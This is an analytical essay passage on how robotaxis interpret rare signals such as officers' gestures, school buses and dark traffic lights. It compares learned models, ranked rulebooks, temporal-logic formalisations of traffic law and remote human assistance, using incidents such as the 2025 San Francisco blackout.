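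Some evidence suggests that this reasoning transfers to unfamiliar tests. Chen and colleagues gave a model software tools for measuring a scene and a written store of lessons from earlier cases. Without further training, it scored 74.4 on a different set of driving questions, while two other ways of using such tools each scored about 57. Adding new lessons to the store raised its score on the original questions by 3.6 points without changing the network. This is attractive for rare signals, because one well-described encounter with an officer could help immediately, without waiting for many more. However, all of these tests measure the model's answers, not whether the car would drive accordingly.

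Training a model to drive can also make it worse at answering questions. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% of the questions in CausalDriveBench correctly, worse than guessing, while the general-purpose model that Chembu and colleagues compared it with got 70.6%. Part of the gap may come from formatting, because they marked an answer wrong if their software could not read it. Another driving model, OpenREAD, scored only 2.3 points below its general-purpose counterpart. Chembu and colleagues attribute the difference to the rewards used in training, with smaller losses where answers were graded separately from driving paths. If they are right, developers can avoid most of the loss by grading the two separately.

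Models that write fluently can still describe things that are not there. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Trustworthy Multimodal Reasoning and Evaluation Benchmark in Complex Urban Scenes*, describe this as a frequent problem in rain, fog, darkness and clutter, when the model falls back on what usually appears in such scenes. Officers are most likely to be directing traffic at crash sites on wet nights, so a model might well report an officer there when none is present. It is far more dangerous for the model to invent an officer waving the car through a red light than to miss a real one.

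Writing out the reasoning also takes time, because the model produces its text one piece at a time. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) treats the reasoning step as the main source of delay, followed by generating the path. NVIDIA measured 99 milliseconds from images to path for Alpamayo-R1 in a car, which is faster than any human driver can react. Larger models contain more knowledge but are slower, and NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents them as a starting point for developing versions that can run in a car. Waymo avoids the problem by having its vision-language model pass hints to a faster system.

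How much the delay matters depends on the signal. A car waiting at a red light can take a full second to work out whether the woman in the junction is an officer. On a freeway at 65 mph, a car covers 29 metres in that second, which may take it past the first few cones.

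## Ranking the rules and reasoning by logic

A model trained on recordings has to learn from them that an officer's directions override a red light. Engineers can instead write such priorities as rules, along with some of the background knowledge behind them, and have the car apply them to whatever its sensors detect. Writing these rules requires no recordings of officers, so the approach is attractive for rare signals.

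### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranking scheme that the robotaxi developer nuTonomy used in its cars. Each rule is a function *r* that gives every possible outcome *x* a number *r*(*x*) ≥ 0, which measures how badly *x* violates the rule. Zero means full compliance. An outcome includes the movements of the car and everyone else in the scene.

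The choice of measure matters most when the car has to break the rule. A speed-limit rule could score 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, but a car that had to exceed the limit briefly could not then improve its score by slowing down again. If the rule counted the seconds spent above the limit, slowing down sooner would give a better score. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes.

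A rulebook is a set of rules ordered by priority, where *r*′ > *r* means that *r*′ has higher priority. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule *r* on which *x* does worse (*r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*)), it does better on some higher-priority rule *r*′ (*r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*)). When the rules form a single ranking without ties, the car compares outcomes on the top rule and moves to the next only if they are equal. A car that is too close to an obstacle to stop will cross a double solid line, because avoiding collisions ranks above keeping to the lane.

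Many planners instead multiply each violation by a weight and add up the results. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats this as the special case in which all rules have equal rank.

nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They wanted public debate and regulation, rather than engineers, to settle the priorities that concern safety and liability, and one of their experiments shows why. Two vehicles suddenly appear 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and the car cannot stop in time. When all collisions counted alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to slow down. When collisions that would be its own fault ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was on the wrong side of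 the road, at a higher speed.

### A stopped school bus

In Waymo's school bus recall, the software drove past stopped buses because it calculated that the car might be in the way. Waymo has not published the calculation, so the numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose the penalty is 10 for passing the bus and 40 × *p* for staying put, where *p* is the software's estimate of the chance that the car is impeding the bus. The car then passes the bus only if *p* is above 0.25. If *p* is 0.1, the penalty for staying is 4, so the car stays. If a new release of the prediction software raises the estimate for the same scene to 0.5, the penalty for staying rises to 20 and the car drives past the stop arm. No rule or weight has changed, so an engineer who reviewed only the weights would not find the cause.

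A strict ranking prevents this. Let *s*(*x*) be 1 if the car passes a bus that is showing its signals and 0 if it doesn't, let *m*(*x*) be the chance of impeding the bus, and rank *s* above *m*. Staying does worse on *m* but better on *s*, so the car stays whatever the value of *p*. Anyone can check this on paper, and changes to the prediction software won't affect it.

Engineers could get the same result by setting a high enough penalty for passing above 40, since *p* cannot exceed 1. They would then have to recheck that it was high enough whenever somebody added another penalty or changed a weight.

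However, the car must also estimate the chance *q* that the bus's signals are active. Going then has an expected violation of *q*, and staying has none, so a strict ranking forbids going whenever *q* is above zero. Detectors rarely output exactly zero, so the car would wait for parked buses with their lights off.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) addresses this problem by giving each rule a measure of risk *ρ*, such as the expected violation, and a threshold *γ*. Only the risk above the threshold counts, which is max(*ρ* − *γ*, 0). If *γ* is 0.01, a 0.3% chance that a bus's signals are active counts as no violation, and the choice depends on lower-ranked rules.

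The ranking therefore makes the car's decision sensitive to its estimate of whether the red lights are flashing, rather than its forecast of whether it is in the way. This is still a considerable improvement, because flashing lights are usually much easier to judge than other people's intentions.

Somebody has to choose the threshold, and that choice can determine what the car does. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car doing 15 metres a second approaches people on the pavement. If it carries on, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody steps out and gets hit. If it slows gently, any collision will be less severe, but the chance rises to 1 in 100 because some pedestrians take the slowing as an invitation to cross. Carrying on is best if the threshold allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision. With a stricter threshold, the car would brake hard or move a metre to the side. Under some measures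 of severity, slowing gently is best.

### An ambulance behind the car

Now an ambulance comes up behind the robotaxi with its siren on, and the robotaxi can make room only by driving past the bus. Let *a*(*x*) be the delay to the ambulance.

If *s* ranks above *a*, the car stays stopped even when all the children have sat down and the driver is just slow to fold in the stop arm. If *a* ranks higher, the car drives past the children whenever it infers that it is delaying an ambulance. This would repeat the fault in Waymo's recall, with an ambulance as the vehicle that supposedly needs room.

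A sensible driver would check for children and, if there were none, pass at walking pace. To reproduce this, an engineer could rank a rule against endangering pedestrians first, then *a*, then *s*. But a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a child would then block the car again, so the top rule needs a threshold. The bus driver may be holding the children back and waving the car on, or the ambulance may be about to turn off before it reaches the bus. Each case needs another exception, as Hart would have expected.

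Exceptions are also awkward to add. Censi and colleagues showed that a new rule is sure to preserve the existing preferences only if it ranks below all the others. An exception for ambulances has to rank near the top, where it may reverse decisions that engineers have already tested, so they would have to repeat the old tests as well as run new ones.

*ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for such rankings, lets the order of rules vary between scenes. Its algorithm swaps the priorities of whole groups of rules until the ranking best fits people's preferences among example drives. This may well give better rankings, but the order is then partly learned from examples, so it could be wrong about conflicts they don't include.

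A car can avoid some conflicts by looking further ahead. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car overtaking a long lorry as it approaches a sign that restricts overtaking. A planner that checks only the next few seconds finds no violation until it is too late to finish the manoeuvre or drop back. A rulebook can then pick the least bad option, but a good driver would not have started overtaking. Similarly, a robotaxi that stops well short of a school bus may leave room to pull aside for an ambulance.

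### Traffic law as formulas

Rules must be precise before they can be ranked, and many researchers write them in temporal logic. Temporal logic adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually" and U means "until". *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) gives "always stay in lane" and "eventually turn left" as examples of what such formulas express.

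The school bus rule could be written as □(*active* ⇒ ¬*pass*), which means that at every moment, if the bus's signals are active, the car does not pass. An officer's order to stop has to be written with "until" (U), as in □(*ordered* ⇒ (*stay* U *released*)). The car must then keep obeying the order while a bus hides the officer, which the car in Waymo's hand-signal recall failed to do. U also requires the release to come eventually, so engineers would use a weaker version that lets the car wait indefinitely.

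*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) gives a method for turning German traffic law into such formulas. The method splits each rule into a premise, which states when the rule applies, and a conclusion, which states what the driver must do. It then extends the premise with the negation of each exception. For example, the ban on passing on the right applies only if the car is not in a lane that is splitting off, an acceleration lane or dense traffic, and is either outside a built-up area or on a motorway.

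Each term then needs a definition that a computer can calculate, and the law often doesn't supply one. Esterle and colleagues found no legal figure for dense traffic, so they chose eight or more vehicles within 20 metres. Drivers who overtake must be "substantially" faster than the vehicle they pass. Courts had set the minimum difference at 10 km/h for lorries, and Esterle and colleagues applied the same figure to cars.

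The translation also exposed a contradiction in the law. Traffic on a German motorway has priority over joining traffic, but where a lane ends, drivers must let each other in one by one. The law does not make the second rule an exception to the first. A programmer who finds such a contradiction before release can at least ask a lawyer about it.

Esterle and colleagues also checked their formulas against recordings of human drivers. In about one in four lane changes, drivers left less than the required safe distance to the car behind. Logic cannot show whether the drivers were careless or the formula was stricter than the law is meant to be.

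*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) reports that researchers have formalised many rules for motorways and junctions and used proof software to verify some of them, including the safe following distance. Most projects cover only part of a traffic code because encoding all of it is laborious.

"Impede" is among the harder terms to define. Chinese law lets drivers change lanes only if they do not impede others, and Yu, Zhao and colleagues tried to define the term in *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (2024). One of their principles is that a car should not cause other vehicles to change their behaviour. If a nearby vehicle does not brake or steer noticeably, they assume that the car has not affected it.

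By that definition, a robotaxi waiting for a stopped school bus doesn't impede it, because the bus is already standing still. A rule of this kind might therefore have caught the mistake in Waymo's software. But Yu and colleagues built a monitor, which evaluates what vehicles have already done. A planner has to choose before the other vehicle reacts, so it has to forecast the reaction and again needs the estimate *p*.

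They based their thresholds on recorded driving because they want a monitor that regulators could use without accusing most drivers of breaking the law. To decide how long a car may straddle a lane line, for instance, they measured lane changes and found that 99% took no more than six seconds. This is a reasonable way to define a vague term, but it would also treat a common bad habit as legal.

### Common sense as a logic program

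Other researchers have tried to write down background knowledge as well as law. In *AUTO-DISCERN*, Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues (2021) wrote 35 driving rules in answer set programming, a logic language suited to defaults with exceptions. For example, the car by default changes lanes to get round an obstacle, unless the next lane is occupied. The program also checks whether its inputs are plausible. If the camera reads a 35 mph sign in a city as 85, a rule about reasonable city speeds overrides the reading.

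The program can print a proof of each decision, listing the rules and facts it used. Kothawade and colleagues wrote that it would in theory always decide correctly if its rules and inputs were correct. They tested it mainly on invented scenarios and on street scenes that people had labelled, so the inputs were correct by design. Individual decisions took up to 0.87 seconds.

A default also applies whenever the program has no evidence of an exception. In the printed proof, a lane counts as clear because the program has found nothing in it. If the detector misses a cyclist, the proof still succeeds. An officer hidden behind a bus would also count as absent unless someone had written a rule about hidden officers.

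Researchers in the same department at the University of Texas at Dallas took a more modest approach in 2026.

In *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on trained networks and used logic only to correct the car's perception. Their program infers the colour of a traffic light from the behaviour of other cars. If the car in front has stopped at the junction, or a group of cars is crossing from the side, the light is probably red.

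One network turns the images from six cameras into a view from above, and another labels each nearby vehicle's movement, such as turning left or going straight on. When at least two vehicles do the same thing in the same place within 20 seconds, the software reports a group. The logic program then checks whether the group's behaviour fits the colour that the light detector reported. If it doesn't, the logic program's result overrides the detector's.

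In one version, the car runs the logic program only when the detector's uncertainty is high. Kimbrell and colleagues tested this version in the CARLA simulator after adding noise to the detector. The table shows the results as percentages.

| Simulated town | Accuracy, detector alone | Accuracy, with logic | Red lights missed, detector alone | Red lights missed, with logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
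| Town 1 | 64 | 96 | 39 | 1 |
| Town 2 | 61 | 83 | 42 | 18 |
| Town 3 | 62 | 84 | 58 | 23 |
| Town 5 | 79 | 94 | 21 | 6 |

These gains are large, but the detector was very weak. In Town 3 it missed well over half of red lights, and a robotaxi that missed even a fifth would never have reached the road. A better detector would leave fewer errors for the logic to correct. The logic program was only about 70% to 95% accurate, so it could make a good detector's results worse if it always overrode the detector when the two disagreed.

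Kimbrell and colleagues describe the case as a malfunctioning traffic light, but in their experiments the car's detector was at fault, and the simulated lights had a correct colour to infer. A light that has lost power has no colour, so the car must instead work out that drivers are taking turns.

They also tested whether the program could infer an unseen obstacle when several cars change lanes at the same place. It scored 100% on recordings with an obstruction in every frame, but a program that always answered "obstruction" would get the same score. In a harder test with animals that the detector had never encountered, the system found 29% of them in one town and 33% in another, while the detector alone found none.

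A car can sensibly infer signals from what other drivers do only when most of them obey. Kimbrell and colleagues suggest that if a group of cars doesn't stop for an apparent stop sign, the observer has probably misread the sign. On East Oltorf Street, four human drivers had passed the school bus by the time the waiting Waymo received its answer, so the same reasoning would have led the Waymo to doubt the stop arms.

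### Looking up the law

A language model can also read the law in its original wording, so engineers don't have to translate it. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the scene and gives them to the model along with the question.

*Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system for Boston, built from city rules, state law, the state driver's manual, twelve court cases and ten unwritten norms. GPT-4o describes the scene from the car's cameras, and the software finds matching passages. The model then judges whether each possible action is legal and safe.

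On 30 written scenarios, retrieval raised the share of correct decisions from 76% to 100%. In one, a school bus has stopped on a divided road, where the Massachusetts manual allows drivers to pass. Without the manual, the model wrongly judged passing illegal. The researchers found the scenarios by reading Boston's rules and the driving manual, so the answers were often in the collection, which makes the 100% less impressive. On 35 photographs of real streets, the system got 32 right.

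The school bus scenario also shows that the model needs correct facts about the road to apply the law. The permission depends on the road being divided, and East Oltorf Street has no physical divider between its two directions. A model that mistook a painted line for a divider would retrieve the right passage but apply it wrongly.

Cai and colleagues' system took 0.67 seconds to give a decision and cite the relevant rules by number, and two seconds to explain the decision in full. They consider this fast enough for choosing manoeuvres but not for steering. In their road test, a person drove while the system ran in parallel.

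Finding the right passages is also difficult. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and asked a language model to match each one to features of the road, such as a junction or roadworks. Without retrieval, when a provision mentioned traffic lights, the model often linked it to junctions or crossings even if the law did not. With ordinary retrieval, the model found 93% of the correct features, but only 40% of the features it chose were correct. Training a short prompt for each feature raised the 40% to 76% without lowering the 93%.

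The system then turned the provisions for a scene into lists of things the car must and must not do. It scored 0.73 and 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how much wording its lists shared with lists written by people. The best rival methods scored 0.36 and 0.39. Shared wording is a crude measure for law, since a single missing condition can reverse what a driver has to do.

Jian and colleagues also used the system to monitor 20 research cars in a Chinese competition, in scenarios designed to provoke violations. More than half of the cars failed to give way to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles. The researchers suspect that many systems treat an ambulance as a moving box, without recording its legal priority. This is a good argument for writing priorities down, although the competition did not test whether the same cars would have given way if they had been given the rules.

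### What a proof covers

A proof that a car follows its rules is only as reliable as the car's judgement of the terms in them. The formula □(*active* ⇒ ¬*pass*) holds for any car that passes only when it takes *active* to be false. On East Oltorf Street, the remote assistant's "No" would have set *active* to false, so a car with this formula could have driven past two extended stop arms while its own monitor recorded full compliance.

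In practice, a trained network usually decides whether such a term is true, and a proof about the ranking cannot correct the network's mistakes. Kant's problem of telling whether a case falls under a rule therefore remains, but now in the definitions of the terms.

However, engineers can choose which judgements the most important rules depend on. "The red lights are flashing" describes something visible, while "the car is impeding the bus" depends on a forecast of what the bus will do. A rulebook that puts rules about visible signals above rules that depend on forecasts will be wrong less often, and its mistakes will be easier to trace. NHTSA had to ask Waymo to explain its software's decision in each school bus incident. A log of rules and violation scores would show whether the car had missed the signals or had ranked something else above them.

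Engineers can also represent a kind of doubt in a rulebook by leaving two rules unranked. The car may then be unable to rank two outcomes, even as equal. nuTonomy's developers added rankings until the order was complete. For an ambulance behind a stopped school bus, they could instead leave the rules unranked and have the car ask a person, as long as the answer came quickly enough to help the ambulance.

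## Help from outside the car: remote staff, safe stops and road data

When a car cannot determine which of two rules takes priority, it can send the question to a person, and robotaxi companies already employ people to answer. This requires less of the software than learning or encoding every case, because the car only has to detect that it is uncertain. But the answer has to be correct and arrive in time for the car to act on it.

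### How a car asks

Suppose a robotaxi reaches roadworks where oddly placed cones could be closing either of two lanes. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the car sends a remote assistant a question, such as which lane the cones close. The assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind to see how the scene developed. The assistant may reply with a fact, a request to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, a suggested path.

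The car keeps monitoring the road, so it can reject or postpone a suggestion. In one of Waymo's videos, the car holds back from a proposed path because a cyclist is about to cross it.

In 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff and published the replies. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, replied that a lorry that gets no answer makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo replied that each request goes to an available assistant certified for that type of question. An answer takes seconds on average, and the car usually resolves the matter itself before the answer arrives. The assistant's next request may come from a different car in a different city.

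Waymo's cars also send requests to remote staff in ambiguous situations that the cars could confidently handle alone. The company calls this a helpful redundancy, and it is helpful when someone is free to answer.

### When a car should ask

Let *p* be the chance that the car's intended action is wrong, *L* the loss from that mistake and *w* the loss from waiting for an answer. The car should ask when *pL* > *w*, or equivalently *p* > *w*/*L*.

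Suppose a ten-second wait does 1 unit of harm and misreading a dark traffic light does 1,000 on average, since most such mistakes end with somebody hooting and a few end in a crash. If remote staff answer in ten seconds, the car should ask them whenever its chance of error is above 0.1%. If an answer takes 30 minutes, the wait does 180 units of harm and the threshold rises to 18%. A car with a 1% chance of error should therefore ask when the wait is ten seconds but not when it is 30 minutes, so a fixed confidence threshold can't be right for both.

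Any estimate of the harm from waiting must include the delay to everyone behind the car, which is very serious if one of them is an ambulance. The car may also have better options than asking for help or driving on, such as creeping forward for a clearer view or parking out of the way.

Remote assistants also make mistakes. If they are wrong with probability *q* and the car follows their answer, asking is worthwhile only when (*p* − *q*)*L* > *w*. Asking makes things worse if the car is already more reliable than the assistant.

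All of this depends on an accurate estimate of *p*. A car is well calibrated if, for example, it is wrong in 1% of the cases where it estimates a 1% chance of error. An overconfident car drives on when it should ask for help. Four of the five models that Kim and colleagues tested on gestures made this mistake, since they hardly ever checked. An underconfident car asks for help too often, and each needless request makes other cars wait.

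A car's error estimates can be well calibrated on average and still fail to trigger a request for help where it is needed. Suppose a car estimates its chance of error at 0.05% at each of 100,000 traffic lights and turns out to be wrong at 50 of them. An engineer who checked only the overall error rate would find the estimate exactly right. But 40 of the 50 errors happen at the 1,000 lights where an officer is directing traffic. The true error rate there is 4%, which is 40 times the 0.1% threshold for asking, yet the car never asks because its estimate is still 0.05%.

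### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But sometimes a car asked a remote assistant to confirm that it should cross, and waited at the junction for the reply.

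Waymo (2026) gives a timeline in a filing to the state commission that regulates robotaxi services. Some traffic lights were out by noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting for them at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

The afternoon and evening form a natural experiment, because the number of requests changed while the cars and their software presumably stayed the same. The comparison is imperfect because the sun set at about 5 p.m., and unlit streets may have given the cars better reason to be uncertain. The afternoon also had problems. A Waymo was blocking traffic when the first firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 p.m., and they had to move it, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal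 Transportation Agency* (2026).

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transport authority, SFCTA, both reported this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but 1,593 is the number of stops, not cars. Some of the stops had causes other than dark lights, such as ordinary congestion. Even if all of them had been at dark lights, the rate would have been about 23 long stops for every 100 dark lights crossed.

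The cars drove away from more than 96% of these stops on their own. In the remaining stops, at most 64, a person retrieved the car. Waymo told KQED that its own roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times.

An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. was 40 minutes late because of a disabled Waymo on its route. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The cars were waiting in a queue for Waymo's staff, and so were the city's emergency dispatchers, who called the company's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes.

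### How the queue grew

Waymo has not published the number of requests, but an invented example shows how quickly a queue can grow. Suppose five staff each handle a request in 30 seconds, so together they clear 600 an hour. If 900 requests arrive every hour, the staff are 300 behind after the first hour, and the next car waits 30 minutes. After two hours, the wait is an hour.

A queue like this also lasts longer than whatever caused it. If requests fall to 500 an hour once the staff are 300 behind, the backlog shrinks by only 100 an hour and takes three more hours to clear. In San Francisco, reports of stranded cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Cars returning to the depot still had to cross intersections where the traffic lights were out.

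Traffic can lengthen the queue for remote help, because a car that waits at a junction holds up others, some of which may then send requests of their own. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so staff may have needed to release them in a particular order. A first-come, first-served queue would not do that, and it would also put a car that is blocking an ambulance behind hundreds that are blocking nobody.

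In the example, the queue would not have formed if the cars had requested confirmation at a third fewer lights. Waymo says it introduced these requests out of caution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked well in smaller outages. But it designed its cars to wait indefinitely for an answer. By the rule above, a car should request confirmation less readily as the wait grows.

### Waymo's remedy and its critics

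Waymo has since added an alert for its staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which prepares the cars there for dark lights and reduces requests. Its representatives told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had also improved staffing for major incidents, but they would not say how many people it had added.

Philip Koopman told Fortune within days of the blackout that Waymo's problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault, because the company could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. He was probably right about the suspension, but the software was also partly at fault. It determined how many requests for help the cars sent, and too many requests lengthen a queue just as too few staff do.

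Smith also raises the possibility that the cars refused suggestions from the staff, or that a poor system for assigning requests made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. He notes that no assistant could have helped if the power cut had taken down the mobile networks. Waymo's remedy has a similar weakness, because the cars need a network to receive news of a regional blackout, and an earthquake could cut both the power and the network.

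In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University concludes that governments need to regulate how companies use remote staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, had to phone Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road during the outage, and that he wanted a direct line to the company for such events. A 2024 state law requires companies to have, by 1 July 2026, a phone line that connects emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds.

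### The people who answer

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one for every 43 cars, though not all the cars are on the road at once. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

These figures set only a loose upper limit on how much help the cars could be getting. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 people working without a break could answer 8,400 an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles that Waymo's fleet drives. The true rate is presumably far lower.

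All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). One senator's office ran the inquiry, not a Senate committee, and it relied on the companies' written answers. Waymo objected that the number of requests is not very informative, since its cars settle most of them before anybody answers. That objection is fair, but it does not apply to the share of requests in which a person's answer changed what the car did. Markey had also asked for that figure, and Waymo kept it confidential.

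Much of the inquiry concerned the distance between the cars and the remote staff. A message takes about 150 milliseconds to travel between a Waymo and an American centre, and about 250 between a Waymo and a foreign one. The report cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous, but it found no equivalent figure for remote assistance. The extra tenth of a second would matter a great deal if staff were steering the car, but it matters much less when they need several seconds to answer a question, and not at all when the car has already been waiting for half an hour.

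Local knowledge is a better reason to care where the assistants are. Waymo's staff in the Philippines hold Philippine driving licences. Every other company requires American licences, except for a few Motional employees who cannot get one because of a disability. Waymo trains its foreign staff in local road rules, and that training has to cover things an American driver learns over years, such as what to do when a school bus has stopped. Yet NTSB found that the "No" about the school bus in Austin, the best-documented wrong answer, came from an assistant in Michigan.

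Nobody outside the companies knows how often assistants are wrong. Waymo grades its assistants on correctness and speed, which can conflict when a scene is confusing. It suspends an assistant's certificate after a mistake until they retrain. An outside firm audited the programme in 2025, but Waymo's summary covers training and procedures and gives no error rate.

Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his report cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt this. The assurance is more believable when the car's own sensors can detect the danger, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. It is much harder for the car to reject a wrong answer about what a signal means when it requested help because it could not interpret the signal confidently.

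Some remote staff can move a car as well as give advice. Tesla's staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 the company had used it only in training.

### Stopping in the wrong place

If no help comes, the car falls back on a minimal risk condition, which usually means stopping. Tandon and colleagues list 11 incidents from 2022 to 2026 to show that this can itself cause harm. Seven involve a vehicle, in one case a delivery robot, that stopped in the way. The other four involve different errors, such as driving away from police officers or through an emergency scene.

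Three of the vehicles that stopped blocked emergency crews. The delivery robot held up a fire engine in 2025, and a car had earlier obstructed police on their way to a mass shooting. In March 2026 a Waymo stopped in front of an ambulance on its way to another mass shooting, in Austin, where three people died and 14 went to hospital. Emergency workers had to move the car by hand.

The survey describes its list as a small sample, and the researchers chose the cases to illustrate a problem, so the list can't show how often stopping goes wrong. It does show that one cause can stop many cars at once. In 2023, about ten robotaxis halted at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach. In Austin, several pulled over during a storm and partly blocked the road, including a ramp.

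A human driver would usually respond to a firefighter's shout. When firefighters meet a stopped robotaxi, they first try to direct it with hand signals, according to the SFMTA filing. If that fails, they talk to the company's remote staff through the car's outside speaker and microphone, and if the staff can't move the car, a firefighter takes control of it.

The weakness is partly in the definition of a minimal risk condition. A stop may reduce the risk to the car and its passengers while raising it for a patient across town. Smith wants the SAE standard to set a minimum for what counts as such a condition. He says a car that simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not is arguably a Level 3 system, which still needs a person to take over when it cannot cope.

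Moving out of the way is not always better than stopping in place. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a woman whom a human driver had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her along the road. Choosing a good fallback therefore depends on reading the scene, even though the car needs a fallback because it couldn't read the scene.

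### Telling the car in advance

A car needs less remote help if it already has information about the road ahead. Waymo's blackout marker is a simple example, and invented figures show why it should work. Suppose a traffic light has lost power on 1 in 10,000 approaches, and the camera fails to see a working light's colour on 1 in 1,000, perhaps because of glare. A light that looks dark has then lost power only about one time in 11, so the car has good reason to ask remote staff. In a region where nine in ten lights have lost power, a light that looks dark has lost power more than 99.9% of the time, so the car can treat it as a four-way stop without asking.

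The marker becomes dangerous if it stays in place after the power returns, because any light that then looks dark is a camera error. A car that still relies on the marker will treat some working red lights as four-way stops and pull out in front of drivers who have a green. At the same rate of 1 camera error in 1,000, this could happen a few times in 7,000 crossings. Waymo could reduce the danger by having each car cancel the marker when it detects lit signals nearby.

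For roadworks, the US transport department's Work Zone Data Exchange gives road agencies a common machine-readable format for publishing lane closures and detours. Tandon and colleagues warn that coverage is limited because it depends on each local agency taking part. They also note that some digital records of kerbs and ramps are updated only once a quarter, so the records won't include cones that a crew put out last night.

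A road closure feed is more useful when it lists a closure than when it doesn't. If the feed covers 60% of closures, an unlisted road is still 40% as likely to be closed as it was before the car checked. A missing closure is also a more serious error than an outdated one, because it may send the car towards people at work, while an outdated one only causes a detour. The car should therefore avoid any listed road and keep looking for cones on every other road.

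Waymo's experience on freeways is the closest thing here to a field trial, and the result was poor. According to NHTSA's recall report, Waymo improved its handling of planned closures after the Phoenix entries and again in June 2026, but its cars drove into closed lanes again after each change. Waymo has not said whether its data included those closures, so the cars either failed to act on a warning or had no warning and also failed to read the cones.

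Some traffic lights also broadcast their current colour, the time until it changes, and a map of the lanes that each signal controls. With the map, the car could determine which light applies to which lane, which camera-based models often get wrong. A light without power usually broadcasts nothing, and the car can learn something from the missing broadcast only if it knows that the light normally transmits. Delay also matters, because a car at 30 mph travels 27 metres in two seconds. If the broadcast indicates green and the camera shows red, the car should stop. An officer directing traffic overrides the light, even if the broadcast and the camera show the same colour.

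Emergency services in San Francisco already send robotaxi companies "avoid the area" messages. During the blackout they sent two about the burning building, at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. At 5:43 a dispatcher called Waymo because one of its cars was blocking a street near the fire, and at 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold. The messages were accurate and prompt but evidently did not clear the street. The city asked Waymo to connect the messages directly to its software, but at the March hearing Waymo's representative would not commit to doing so.

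A direct connection would save the minutes a person takes to read the message and act on it, but it would also remove the person who might notice that the address is wrong. A mistaken message could send a whole fleet away from the wrong street, or into the one that needs to be cleared.

### Judgement of its own, or somebody else's

Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, doubts that a car is in autonomous mode when it "phones a friend" by asking remote staff for help. The newsletter Changing Lanes replies to such critics that remote assistance is neither new nor particularly interesting, since the staff only provide guidance. Under the SAE definitions, the car is still driving while it takes advice, but that does not settle whether the judgement it uses is its own or the staff's.

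A driver who stops at a confusing row of cones and asks a road worker which lane is open shows good judgement, even though the worker supplies the answer. She has noticed that she doesn't know and has picked somebody who probably does. She also stops trusting his answer if a lorry then comes towards her in the lane he pointed to.

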